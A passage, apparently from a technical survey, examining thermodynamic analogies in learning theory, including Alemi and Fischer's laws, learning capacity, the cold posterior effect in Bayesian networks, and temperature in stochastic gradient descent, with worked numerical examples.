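| 10,000 fair coins, averaged | 0.02 | 49 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 4 |
| Shop with 20,000 products | 0.10 | 3.5 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 2 |
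| One coin, majority choice | 0.08 | 0.12 | 2 | 0.16 | 2 |

Wang and Mao's bound is useful in all three problems, but it is always a little weaker than the better of the other two bounds. For the coins and the shop, its usefulness comes entirely from stability. Wang and Mao acknowledge that in the shop their measures of information don't shrink as n grows, so the improvement comes from β.

This limits what the repair can do for neural networks. Wang and Mao note that a model that fits all its training examples perfectly tends to be unstable, and modern networks often fit them perfectly. For such classifiers, information-based bounds can be more useful than stability-based ones, and in some cases they match the best possible rates.

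### Large values and the direction of the theorems

These counterexamples don't contradict the theorems, which only give an upper bound on the generalization gap. When relative entropy is large, the theorems allow overfitting but don't imply that it has occurred.

For Gibbs posteriors at a known temperature, more symmetrised information means a larger generalisation gap, by an exact formula. For other training procedures, a large relative entropy does not necessarily mean a large gap, but it is a reason to check the model's loss on held-out data.

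## Do the laws of thermodynamics say anything new about learning?

Alemi and Fischer derive counterparts of the zeroth, first and second laws of thermodynamics and of the Maxwell relations from the slopes of their optimal surface. They call this a formal analogy "without any physical content". Most of these laws restate facts about smooth surfaces and optimisation. Other researchers have since drawn measurable consequences from some of the ideas, several of which statisticians already knew.

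### The first law

On the optimal surface, the smallest achievable rate R is a function of the classification error C, the distortion D and the relative entropy S. The multipliers γ, δ and σ are its slopes, so for small changes

$$dR=-\gamma\,dC-\delta\,dD-\sigma\,dS.$$

If δ is 0.5, for example, lowering the distortion by 0.01 nats raises the rate by 0.005 nats when C and S stay fixed.

Alemi and Fischer call the content of this law "fairly vacuous", because any smooth function of three variables obeys an equation of the same form. The physical first law has more content because physicists can measure heat and work separately and check that they add up to the change in energy. In the learning version, the slopes come from the surface itself, so there are no separate measurements to check.

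Gao and Chaudhari interpret the law as conservation of information, but R + D + C is not constant across the surface. In the photograph example, it is 2.77 nats for the constant code and 2.08 for the species code. The law only gives the rates at which the three functionals trade off against each other near one point.

Balsubramani derives a different first law, for distributions over data, which splits a change in loss into "work", the part that better training could remove, and "heat", the part due to noise in the data. Suppose a model predicts heads 90% of the time for a fair coin. Its loss is 1.20 nats per toss, of which better training could remove 0.51, while the other 0.69 come from the coin's randomness. This split is useful, but it is a standard identity in information theory, where the expected negative log-likelihood equals the entropy of the source plus the relative entropy of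 the source to the model.

### The zeroth law

Under the zeroth law of thermodynamics, two bodies that are each in thermal equilibrium with a third are in equilibrium with each other, which is why thermometers work. Alemi and Fischer's version couples two models by joining their codes, so that their rates and relative entropies add. A designer then draws new weights for both models from the distribution that minimizes total relative entropy while keeping the total rate the same. This is a Gibbs distribution with a single temperature σ, so each model's rate stays the same only if the two temperatures were already equal.

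Two lamp tables show the effect if we count wrong entries instead of using the rate. Suppose one table follows the Gibbs distribution at T = 0.5 and the other at T = 2. Together they have an average of 4.97 wrong entries and a total relative entropy of 3.58 nats. If both are at T = 0.90, they still have 4.97 wrong entries on average, but the relative entropy falls to 2.65 nats.

A designer who penalises relative entropy more heavily in one part of a model than in another therefore ends up with more relative entropy than necessary for the same total loss. This follows from a general rule of constrained optimisation that the best solution trades one quantity for the other at the same rate everywhere. Heat also flows between touching bodies on its own, whereas two networks exchange nothing unless a designer samples their weights together.

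### A Maxwell relation and its two experiments

Physicists use Maxwell relations to find quantities that no instrument measures directly. According to one of these relations, the rate at which a gas's entropy changes with volume at constant temperature equals the rate at which its pressure changes with temperature at constant volume. Physicists can therefore calculate changes in entropy from pressure measurements.

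Alemi and Fischer's main example is

$$\left.\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial C}\right|_{D,S}=\left.\frac{\partial\gamma}{\partial D}\right|_{C,S},$$

where the subscripts list the quantities that stay fixed. Each side is minus the same mixed second derivative of R, and the order of differentiation doesn't matter for a smooth function. The two sides describe different experiments:

- Train several models with the same distortion but different classification errors. For each one, measure δ, the extra rate needed per nat of reduction in distortion. Record how fast δ changes with the classification error.
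- Train several models with the same classification error but different distortions. For each one, measure γ, the extra rate needed per nat of reduction in classification error. Record how fast γ changes with the distortion.

Both experiments are awkward because designers set the multipliers, not the functionals. An equivalent symmetry is easier to test. Gao and Chaudhari use the fact that D and C are the slopes of the minimum of R + δD + γC with respect to δ and γ. A small increase in γ must therefore change D by as much as an equal increase in δ changes C.

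Suppose the input is a number from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, the label is another such number, half of whose variance the input explains, and the code is the input plus Gaussian noise. The best noise level for each pair of multipliers gives these values:

| δ | γ | Distortion D (nats) | Classification error C (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.870 | 1.216 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.837 | 1.208 |
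| 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.726 | 1.184 |

Raising γ by 0.1 lowers D by 0.032 nats, and raising δ by 0.1 lowers C by 0.032 nats.

The relation assumes that the surface is smooth and that the trained models lie on it. If the distributions can be chosen freely, the surface is made of flat faces. The slopes are constant on each face, so both sides of the relation are zero there. At the edges between faces the slopes jump, so neither side exists. The relation can therefore be informative only for restricted models such as real networks, for which smoothness has to be assumed. A failed test would probably mean that training had not reached the optimum or that the surface had a kink.

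Alemi and Fischer's toy experiments tested none of these relations. The nearest test is in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, which checks Maxwell relations for image classifiers after fitting a smooth quadratic function to the entropy estimates. Those relations come from an analogy between network weights and an ideal gas, and they don't involve the four functionals.

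Another relation in Alemi and Fischer's list would bear directly on overfitting. Under this relation, the rate at which S changes with classification error, at fixed σ, equals minus the rate at which γ changes with σ, at fixed classification error. Since S is hard to compute, a designer could in principle use the relation to find differences in S from measurements of γ, as physicists find changes in entropy from measurements of pressure, though Alemi and Fischer did not try this.

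For exponential families, a class of models that includes the Gaussian, Balsubramani finds a similar symmetry without an extra assumption about smoothness. Suppose a model describes people by height and weight, with one parameter for each. A small increase in the height parameter changes the average weight by as much as an equal increase in the weight parameter changes the average height. Both changes are proportional to the covariance of height and weight, which statisticians already knew as an entry of the Fisher information matrix.

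### The second law does not prevent memorisation

Suppose a noisy training process follows the same random rule at every step, and the next weights depend only on the current ones. Then the relative entropy between any two distributions of weights evolving under this rule never rises. One of the two can be the stationary distribution, so the relative entropy to it never rises either. If the stationary distribution is uniform, ordinary entropy never falls, which is the familiar second law. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) proves that a wider family of distances between distributions also never rises.

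If the stationary distribution is a Gibbs distribution, the relative entropy to it is the excess free energy divided by the temperature. This relative entropy never rises during training, so free energy never rises either. But the relative entropy to the prior, which measures overfitting risk, starts at zero and normally rises as the model learns.

In the lamp example, suppose each entry of the table starts as a fair coin flip. At every step, each entry has a one-half chance of being redrawn from the Gibbs distribution at T = 1.

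| Step | Average wrong entries | Relative entropy to the final state (nats) | Relative entropy to the prior (nats) | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 1.20 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 3.84 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 4.11 |
| 2 | 3.27 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 3.88 |
| 3 | 2.98 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 3.82 |
| Final state | 2.69 | 0 | 1.11 | 3.80 |

At T = 0.1, the relative entropy to the final state still falls, from 43 nats to zero, as the second law requires. But the final state is now almost exactly the copied table, and the relative entropy to the prior rises to 6.93 nats. The second law guarantees an approach to the final state, and at a low temperature that state is memorisation. Alemi and Fischer note that an ideal optimiser would take every starting point to the same optimum, so S would diverge and nothing would stop the network from memorising its training set.

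Harel and colleagues' bound still applies, so the relative entropy to the prior is at most the drop in average loss divided by the temperature. For the lamps, this bound is 2.3 nats at T = 1, about twice the actual relative entropy. At T = 0.1 it is 50 nats, far more than the 6.93 nats needed to memorise every colour.

The argument also requires the random rule to stay the same, but engineers usually lower the learning rate during training, which changes the final state. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) relates the second law to a different inequality. After the learning rate drops, the part of the loss caused by noise decays towards the level for the new rate but never falls below it. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) uses entropy production, a measure of how irreversible training is. Entropy production equals the total fall in free energy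 only in an idealised case and, according to the paper, does not directly determine a model's final performance.

Under Balsubramani's second law, when one model changes to another, the average change in energy under the old model is never less than the change in free energy. The difference between the two changes is the relative entropy of the old model to the new one, so the law restates the fact that relative entropy is never negative. One version in the paper takes the average under the prior instead, which makes the inequality false in general.

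### Moving along the surface

Gao and Chaudhari used the surface to control training. Their "iso-classification" process changes δ and γ together while keeping the classification error constant, much as a physicist might compress a gas slowly at constant temperature. Each step changes δ by −α ∂C/∂γ and γ by α ∂C/∂δ, where α sets the step size, so the two effects on C cancel. A short period of training then returns the network to the surface.

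They ran the process on MNIST from five starting points and on CIFAR-10 from four. In one MNIST run, δ rose from 0.25 to 3.5 and γ from 4 to 26. In each MNIST run, accuracy on new images stayed constant, at between 92% and 98% depending on the starting point, while the rate and distortion changed considerably.

They also transferred a network from the digits 0 to 4 to the digits 5 to 9 by gradually changing the mixture of training images. Its accuracy stayed constant and ended at the same level as that of a network trained from scratch on the new digits. Ordinary fine-tuning began with very low accuracy on the new digits, but the final accuracies of the two methods differed only slightly.

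These experiments show that designers can keep a network close to the surface while changing the multipliers. They don't test a thermodynamic law, because the two effects on C would cancel if C were any smooth function of two settings. Gao and Chaudhari describe thermodynamics as only an inspiration for their work.

They also left out S, so the constant accuracy they observed on new images isn't guaranteed. They suggested a similar process that would keep the right-hand side of a PAC-Bayes bound constant during fine-tuning, but left it for future work.

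### Learning capacity

LaMont and Wiggins obtained a measurable quantity by treating the number of examples n as the inverse temperature. The ratio Z(n+1)/Z(n) is the probability that a Bayesian model gives to the next example. The counterpart of average energy is therefore u(n), the expected loss on an unseen example, and not the training loss. The counterpart of heat capacity is the learning capacity,

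$$\kappa(n)=-n^2\,\frac{du}{dn}.$$

In a regular model with d parameters, u(n) is the best achievable loss plus d/(2n), so κ is d/2. This is the same pattern as equipartition in physics, where each independent way a body can store energy adds the same amount to its heat capacity. The link to equipartition was new, but statisticians already knew that each parameter adds 1/(2n) to the loss on new data, and Akaike's information criterion, a standard rule for choosing between models, relies on this.

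For large n, the learning capacity κ approaches the learning coefficient λ, the rate at which relative entropy grows with log n. That rate hardly depends on the prior, so κ avoids one weakness of relative entropy as a measure of overfitting risk. Suppose each training set of 100 observations has its own true mean, drawn from the prior. Raising the prior variance from 1 to 1,000,000 increases the average relative entropy from 2.31 to 9.21 nats, but κ rises only from 0.49 to 0.50 and the generalisation gap barely changes.

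κ can also be much smaller than d/2. LaMont and Wiggins calculated it for a mixture of two kinds of decaying particle, with three free parameters and 100 observations. It was 1.5, as equipartition predicts, when both kinds were equally common, and 0.61 when only one was present and the data left the other's decay rate undetermined.

Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, measured κ for neural networks. For each dataset size, they trained 100 networks with different subsets and starting weights, and measured their loss on held-out examples. They then fitted a smooth curve to the losses and calculated κ from its slope. The table gives the results for the largest datasets.

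| Network | Data | Weights | Learning capacity | Loss on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 100 units | MNIST | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 | 0.09 |
| LeNet (convolutional) | MNIST | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 | 0.04 |
| All-convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 | 0.53 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 | 0.43 |
| Recurrent network | Wikipedia text | 13,480,817 | 5,777 ± 1,151 | 5.53 |
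| LSTM (recurrent, with a memory) | Wikipedia text | 13,962,014 | 14,762 ± 2,345 | 4.86 |

The learning capacity was less than 2% of the number of weights in every case. This supports the view that the data constrain only a small part of a large network.

The evidence that κ predicts performance is weaker. Chen and colleagues ranked models trained on datasets of the same size by κ and by loss on new data. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.40 for MNIST, 0.22 for CIFAR-10 and −0.03 for text. In the table, the network with the larger κ has the lower loss for both photographs and text.

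Chen and colleagues also compared loss with κ for networks of different widths. The loss on new data can fall, rise and fall again as the number of weights increases, a pattern known as double descent. But this loss rose steadily with κ for all but the largest dataset, where they found no significant trend.

Part of this agreement follows from the definition. Where κ is constant, the loss on new data is κ/n higher than it would be with unlimited data, so a larger κ means a larger excess. Calculating κ also requires held-out examples at many dataset sizes, so κ can't replace a held-out test, but it can indicate how much more data would help. For the Wide ResNet, κ/n is 5,805/50,000, or 0.12 nats, so unlimited data would lower its loss from 0.43 to about 0.31 if κ stayed constant.

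Chen and colleagues compared κ with a PAC-Bayes estimate of how many directions in weight space the data constrain. The rank correlation was 0.99 for the one-layer network but a non-significant 0.2 for LeNet. They also argue that κ equals the learning coefficient for large n. That holds for the Bayesian posterior, but they trained their networks with gradient descent. When they used Langevin dynamics to approximate the posterior, the estimates of κ were much larger. They describe the correspondence between n and inverse temperature as "neither new nor unique".

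### Is singular fluctuation a specific heat?

The learning coefficient determines how fast relative entropy grows, but a different quantity, which Watanabe calls the singular fluctuation, ν, determines the generalisation gap of a Bayesian model. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) defines ν, which at T = 1 is half the sum of the posterior variances of the training examples' log-likelihoods, averaged over datasets in the limit of large n.

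The gap is then 2ν/n, up to terms that shrink faster than 1/n. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) shows that the learning coefficient drops out because it raises the training loss and the loss on new data by the same amount. In regular models that contain the true distribution, λ and ν both equal d/2, so relative entropy and the gap depend on the same number. In singular models such as neural networks, λ and ν generally differ, as *Statistical inference for quantum singular models* (2024) notes. Two singular models can therefore have different gaps even if their relative entropies grow equally fast.

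Plummer identifies ν with specific heat, the heat capacity of a fixed amount of a substance. A model's heat capacity comes from the variance of its total training loss, which Plummer equates with the sum of the variances of the losses on individual examples. The two are equal for the lamps because each table entry affects only one example, but in general the variance of a sum also includes covariances.

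In the Gaussian-mean example with 100 observations and a prior variance of 1, half the sum of the variances of the individual losses is 0.49, but half the variance of the total loss is 0.25. When the estimate of the mean rises, the loss falls for observations above it and rises for those below it, so much of the variation cancels in the total.

The 2019 paper's formula for the average training loss shows what the heat capacity is. At inverse temperature b, the total loss averages a constant plus λ/b − ν(b), where ν(b) is the singular fluctuation at that temperature. Combining this with the variance identity behind thermodynamic integration gives

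$$b^2\,\mathrm{Var}_b(U)\approx\lambda+b^2\,\frac{d\nu}{db},$$

averaged over datasets. The heat capacity is therefore the learning coefficient plus a correction. It equals ν in regular models, where λ and ν are both d/2 and ν doesn't change with temperature, but it need not equal ν in singular models.

Plummer's experiments estimated ν from the separate variances, so this error doesn't affect them. For a mixture of two Gaussians with 200 observations, the estimate fell smoothly as the temperature fell, closely following the uncertainty about how many observations belonged to each component. Plummer presents the work as unifying known identities, without new asymptotic formulas.

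Watanabe's *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) had already expressed the gap through two training errors, one for the average prediction of the posterior and one for single draws from it. The related criterion WAIC takes the posterior variance of each training example's log-likelihood, sums these variances, divides by n, and adds the result to the training loss. In the Gaussian-mean example, the added term and the actual gap in negative log-likelihood are both 0.0099 nats. Neither calculation requires held-out data or the relative entropy to the prior, but both require draws from the Bayesian posterior.

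## Does training behave like a system at a fixed temperature?

Temperature can mean the coefficient T on relative entropy or the strength of the random motion in stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A designer sets T directly and influences the random motion through the learning rate and batch size. If this motion brought the network's weights to a Gibbs distribution, the two temperatures would be equal.

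### Bayesian networks predict better when cooled

Bayes' rule sets T = 1 on the total loss. If the prior and likelihood are right and the calculation is exact, no other temperature predicts better on average. But *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth et al., 2020) found that neural networks predict better at lower temperatures, which is called the cold posterior effect.

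Wenzel and colleagues sampled weights with a form of Langevin dynamics and averaged the predictions of the sampled networks. They first tested ResNet-20, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. At T = 1, the average of 27 sampled networks predicted worse than a single network from ordinary training. The predictions improved clearly below T = 0.1 and were still better than the single network's at T = 0.0001. A second network, which classified film reviews as positive or negative, predicted best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

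Their definition of cooling differs slightly from the free energy of a model, because it raises the prior as well as the likelihood to the power 1/T:

$$p_T(w)\propto\bigl(q(w)\,e^{-E(w)}\bigr)^{1/T}.$$

With a Gaussian prior of variance s², this is the Gibbs distribution at temperature T for a narrower prior of variance T s². Cooling to T = 0.1 therefore has the same effect as counting every training example ten times and dividing the prior variance by ten. For a mean estimated from 100 observations with a prior variance of 1, cooling to 0.1 reduces the posterior variance from 0.0099 to about 0.001, whether or not the cooling also applies to the prior.

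Cooling was already common. Wenzel and colleagues list earlier papers that gave relative entropy a weight between ½ and 0.00001, and one in which a programming mistake cooled the posterior. They knew of no published work in Bayesian deep learning that performed well at T = 1.

### Competing explanations

Wenzel and colleagues first checked their sampling for errors. Statistics of the simulated motion agreed well with the values that Langevin dynamics should produce. Batches of 32 to 256 examples all gave a best temperature below 1. The researchers also generated artificial data from the prior, so that T = 1 had to be best. On these data their sampler agreed with a slower method that has no sampling bias, and both did best at T = 1.

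That left the prior and the likelihood. ResNet-20 networks sampled from the standard Gaussian prior tend to assign nearly every image to the same few classes, so this prior is a poor starting belief. But changing its variance didn't remove the effect, and larger networks needed lower temperatures.

The likelihood was also suspect because Wenzel and colleagues had trained on randomly flipped and shifted copies of the photographs (data augmentation), which the standard likelihood doesn't account for. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) reported near-optimal performance without cooling and called the effect largely an artefact of augmentation. Later work found that the effect can persist even when the likelihood accounts for augmentation properly.

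Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argued that the usual priors overstate the noise in the labels. People have labelled benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 carefully, so labelling the same image again would usually give the same label. In the lamp example, T = 1 corresponds to the belief that each lamp shows its favourite colour 73% of the time, so an entry drawn from the Gibbs distribution is wrong 27% of the time even if the lamps always show their favourites. At T = 0.1 it is wrong 0.005% of the time, as it would be for someone who believed the lamps were 99.995% reliable.

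For the lamps, cooling is therefore Bayes' rule with a better likelihood, but in general it also changes the prior. Suppose a network gives the correct one of two labels a probability of 0.9. At T = ½, cooling squares the two probabilities to 0.81 and 0.01. Dividing by their sum, 0.82, gives the correct label a sharper probability of 0.988. For a network that gives each label a probability of 0.5, the squares sum to only 0.5. The cooled posterior keeps these sums as extra factors, one per training example, so it favours networks that are confident on the training inputs. For the lamps, the sum is the same for every table, so it cancels.

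*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) claims that a simple change of likelihood always accounts for cooling, a claim that Wenzel and colleagues rejected. It argues that the benefit of cooling is neither surprising nor discouraging, since every practical model is partly wrong. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) shows that cooled posteriors are proper Bayesian posteriors for a different combination of likelihood and prior. It also proves that cooling helps a wrong model only if its Bayesian posterior underfits, meaning that it fits even the training data poorly.

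In the most recent study, *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) attribute the benefit of cooling mainly to the method of approximation. They compared seven approximate methods, four families of prior and temperatures from 1 down to 0.0000001 on three image datasets. They left out data augmentation, so it can't explain their results. The choice of prior made little difference. Cooling clearly helped methods that give each weight its own independent Gaussian, but mattered much less for methods that train several networks together and push them apart.

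*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Cheng et al., 2026) suggests an explanation. Independent Gaussians can be too narrow for each weight and still make the predictions too uncertain. In the earlier example of two weights with a correlation of 0.99, independent Gaussians keep only 2% of each weight's variance. If each weight's exact variance is 1, the difference between the weights has a variance of 0.02 in the exact posterior but 0.04 in the approximation. Predictions that depend on this difference are therefore too uncertain, and halving the temperature corrects them.

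These results cover only simple priors with fixed settings. Cheng and colleagues note that priors with heavier tails than a Gaussian weakened the effect in earlier experiments with more accurate sampling. Researchers may therefore disagree about the cause because the effect has several, whose importance depends on the method.

Temperature matters little when data are plentiful. *Priors Matter* (2025) cites a proof that cooling doesn't affect predictions under several conditions, including a large sample. With 100 observations of a Gaussian whose mean is 0, the log loss on the next observation is higher than a perfect prediction's by 0.00488 nats at T = 1 and 0.00490 nats at T = 0.1. But in the paper's own experiments, programs that learned simple games by trial and error, starting with very little data, scored clearly higher as the temperature fell.

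### Noisy labels need more weight on relative entropy

Cooling gives relative entropy less weight, but a theoretical analysis of noisy labels recommends the opposite. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, studied a learner that chooses the posterior p with the smallest value of

$$n\,H(\hat e)+T\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q).$$

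Here ê is the posterior's average error rate on the training labels, and H(ê) is the entropy in bits of a coin with that chance of heads. The first term is roughly the number of bits needed to specify which labels the predictor gets wrong, and it replaces the energy. At T = 1, the learner follows Bayes' rule for a model in which noise flips each label with the same probability, and estimates that probability from the data.

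Suppose one good predictor is wrong 10% of the time, whatever the size of the dataset, so listing its errors takes 0.469 bits per example. Suppose there is also an endless list of poor predictors, each wrong 27% of the time, with independent errors. Each poor predictor has probability 0.73ⁿ of fitting all n training labels by luck, so one that does should appear among the first 1/0.73ⁿ or so. Naming it takes about 0.454 bits per example. At T = 1 the lucky predictor has the smaller total, so the learner chooses it over the good one, however large n is.

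More generally, the learner picks a lucky predictor with true error e if T log₂(1/(1 − e)) is less than 0.469. For T up to 1, the worst possible error in the long run is therefore 1 − 2^(−0.469/T). For T above 1, the learner does better to accept a few training errors, and the formula is longer. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro proved that these values are exact: no source of data can produce a larger long-run error, and some sources come arbitrarily close. The table gives the values for a best predictor with 10% error.

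| Weight T on relative entropy | Worst long-run error |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 48% |
| 1 (Bayes' rule) | 28% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 5 | 12% |

No fixed weight brings the error down to 10%. The weight has to grow with the number of examples n, but more slowly than n/log n. The best weight is about √(n/(K + log₂ n)), where K is the relative entropy of the good predictor in bits. With 10,000 examples and K = 10, this is about 21. If the weight grows faster than n, the data eventually stop influencing the learner.

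A Bayesian can reproduce a weight other than 1 only with a prior on the noise level that changes with the number of examples. Any fixed prior gives the same long-run behaviour as T = 1.

These theorems describe the worst case and allow any source of data, including sources whose label errors depend on the input, which the Bayesian model rules out. The cold posterior experiments used carefully labelled benchmarks and networks that underfitted at T = 1. The two results are compatible because relative entropy should get more weight when labels are noisy and less when labels are clean and the network underfits. In Achille and Soatto's experiments, for example, networks ignored random labels only when that weight was high enough. The best value depends on the data, the model and the approximation, so T = 1 is a reasonable default only for a model that is nearly right.

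### How random motion leads to a Gibbs distribution

The other temperature describes how the parameters move during training. Langevin dynamics adds Gaussian noise to every step of gradient descent on an energy E. If the noise has variance 2ηT in every direction, where η is the step size, the process samples from a Gibbs distribution at temperature T.

To see why, imagine a large cloud of networks, each taking its own random steps, with density p(w). The gradient pushes every network downhill with velocity −∇E. The noise has no preferred direction, but more networks leave a crowded region than enter it, so the cloud spreads as if each network had an extra velocity −T∇log p. The total, as *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* writes it, is

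$$v=-\nabla\bigl(E+T\log p\bigr).$$

The cloud stops changing when E + T log p is the same everywhere, so p is proportional to exp(−E/T). Replacing E with E − T log q adds a prior q, and p is then proportional to q(w) exp(−E/T), the distribution with the lowest free energy.

This derivation assumes very small steps. For a single weight with energy ½kw², the Gibbs distribution has variance T/k. With a finite step size η, the variance is T/k divided by 1 − ηk/2, which is about 5% larger than the Gibbs value when ηk = 0.1.

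SGD has noise without anyone adding it, because the gradient from a batch differs from the gradient over the whole training set. Suppose the gradient from one example has variance σ² in each direction. A batch of B examples then adds noise of variance η²σ²/B to each step. Setting this equal to 2ηT gives

$$T=\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{2B},$$

which is why several studies set temperature proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. With σ² = 1, batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.1, T is about 0.0004 on the average loss. For 50,000 examples, Bayes' rule corresponds to 0.00002, so this training would be about 20 times too hot. A learning rate of 0.005 would match it.

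### Which assumptions does ordinary training break?

SGD matches Langevin dynamics only if its noise is equally strong in every direction, at every setting of the weights, and throughout training. Ordinary training violates all three conditions.

*Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning* (Zhang, Saxe and colleagues, 2018) points out that near a minimum the noise is strongest in the directions in which the loss curves most. If two weights have curvatures of 100 and 1, and noise variances in the same ratio, a Gibbs distribution would have a variance 100 times smaller along the steep direction. SGD gives both directions the same variance, η/2B, because the stronger noise along the steep direction exactly offsets the stronger pull toward the minimum.

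Zhang and colleagues argued that such noise drives SGD out of narrow minima and leaves it in wide ones. They also derived a free energy in which wide minima have more entropy and the temperature is the number of weights per training example. Their experiment used 1,320 weights and 500 images, which gives a temperature of 2.6. At that temperature, a minimum whose curvature is smaller by a factor of e in every direction could have a loss 1.3 nats per example higher and still have the same posterior probability. This temperature rises as the data become scarcer, so it is comparable to the weight on relative entropy, and it doesn't depend on the batch size.

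If the noise differs by direction, the weights can still settle into a stationary distribution, but the training loss is no longer its energy. As *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* explains, Chaudhari and Soatto showed in 2018 that this is a Gibbs distribution whose energy is a different function, which depends on both the loss and the noise. A formula for this function is known only in special cases, such as linear regression.

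The weights may also keep circling. For example, if the loss is ½(a² + 3b²) and noise pushes the weights a and b equally hard, with a correlation of 0.5 between the pushes, the distribution of weights over many training runs settles into a fixed, tilted ellipse. Individual networks still drift around the minimum about once every 13 units of time, where one unit is the time gradient descent alone takes to shrink a by a factor of e. A body in equilibrium at one temperature has no such steady circulation. Chaudhari and Soatto reported that SGD in deep networks ends in limit cycles, which are closed loops in weight space.

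Learning rates usually change during training as well. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* treats the learning-rate schedule as an outside force that continually changes the free energy, much as a moving piston changes the conditions of a gas. The distribution then moves toward a target that keeps changing, and may never reach it.

### Measuring a temperature from loss and entropy

Sadrtdinov and colleagues tried to infer the temperature from the results of training instead of assuming a formula for it. They trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one with 8 channels and one with 64. Each run used a fixed learning rate, batches of 128 and 1.6 million steps. After every step they rescaled the weights to length 1, which kept them on a unit sphere, so that growing weights couldn't change the effective step size. Their free energy is, up to a constant, that of a model with a uniform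 prior over this sphere.

They estimated entropy from the distances between 1,000 weight vectors from the same run and their 50 nearest neighbours. Larger distances mean higher entropy. The unknown constant in this estimate cancels when they compare learning rates. But 1,000 points span at most 999 directions, far fewer than the network's weight space has, so the estimate is a rough guide to the true entropy.

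In the small network, loss and entropy settled at all but the lowest learning rates, and the values they settled at rose with the learning rate. Sadrtdinov and colleagues left out the lowest rates, and also the highest, at which the weights moved almost at random. For each remaining rate, they looked for a temperature at which that run had a lower free energy than the runs at all other rates. They found one over a wide range of learning rates, and it rose steadily with the learning rate.

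The large network behaved similarly at learning rates between 0.001 and 0.01. At lower rates its loss and entropy never stopped falling, so the researchers divided the change in loss by the change in entropy as training went on. This ratio fell steadily towards zero.

The difference comes from the noise. If a network can fit every training example perfectly, the gradient from each example is zero at the best weights, so the noise vanishes as training approaches them. The small network can't fit all the examples, so their gradients still differ at the minimum and the noise persists. The results only partly confirm this explanation for the large network. Its noise weakened more slowly than the full gradient, which shouldn't happen if it could fit every example, but the two weakened at nearly the same rate with smaller training sets.

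#### How much holds by construction

In equilibrium, a system's temperature equals the slope of its energy against its entropy. Sadrtdinov and colleagues use this slope to define the temperature of training, and they acknowledge that each run then minimises free energy "by construction". The remaining questions to test are whether a suitable temperature exists and whether it rises with the learning rate.

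The test can fail. Suppose three learning rates give entropies of 0, 1 and 2 nats and losses of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.8. The middle run has the lowest free energy at any temperature between 0.2 and 0.6. If its loss were 1.5 instead, no temperature would work, because it would need a temperature of at least 0.5 to beat the first run and at most 0.3 to beat the last. The runs therefore pass only if the loss rises more steeply as entropy increases. If they pass and entropy rises with the learning rate, the temperature must rise with it too.

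Passing the test doesn't mean that the weights follow a Gibbs distribution. In the example with curvatures of 100 and 1, SGD spreads the weights equally in both directions, with some variance v. The average loss is 50.5v and the entropy is log v plus a constant, so the slope of loss against entropy is 50.5v. SGD passes because this slope exists at every learning rate and rises with the learning rate. But a Gibbs distribution with the same average loss has 1.62 nats more entropy, and therefore a lower free energy at a temperature equal to the slope. The experiment can't detect this because it compares SGD runs only with each other.

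Sadrtdinov and colleagues didn't vary the batch size or test momentum or adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which most large models use. Their results support only the conclusion that the loss and entropy of a small network trained at a fixed learning rate vary together as they would in a system with a temperature.

### An ideal gas of weights

*Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, starts from a formula for the temperature instead. It considers networks whose output depends only on the direction of the weights, so multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change it. Normalisation layers, which are common in modern networks, give many weights this property.

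The length r of the weight vector still matters for training, and two effects determine it. The gradient is always at right angles to the weights, because moving along them doesn't change the loss. By Pythagoras' theorem, every noisy step then makes the vector longer. Weight decay makes it shorter by shrinking the weights a little at each step.

Let d be the number of weights, p the strength of weight decay, and σ² the variance of the batch gradient in each direction when the weights have length 1. At length r this variance is σ²/r². A noisy step then adds about η²σ²(d − 1)/r² to r², and weight decay removes 2ηp r². When the two balance,

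$$p\cdot\frac{r^2}{2}=\frac{d-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{2r^2}.$$

This is the ideal gas law pV = RT if weight decay is the pressure p, V = r²/2 is the volume, T = ησ²/2r² is the temperature and R = (d − 1)/2. Doubling the weight decay at a fixed learning rate reduces the volume by 29% and raises the temperature by 41%.

The balance depends only on the total strength of the noise, and the loss function doesn't appear in it. The rest of the analogy needs the stronger assumption that the noise is equally strong in all directions along the sphere. Under that assumption, the direction of the weights follows a Gibbs distribution with the training loss as its energy, and the weights minimise a free energy with an extra term pV.

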